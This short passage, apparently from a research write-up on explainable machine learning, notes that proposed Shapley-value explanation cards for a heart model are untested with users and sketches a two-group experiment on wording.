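Researchers have tested little else. Users have not yet tried the explanation cards proposed for the heart model, and the text experiment with people measured only how much they felt they understood. A better test of wording would give two groups the same Shapley values, one with the usual chart and the other with a sentence stating the comparison group and what the values don't predict. Both groups would then say what happens to the prediction when a feature changes, and the researchers could check their answers by running the model.
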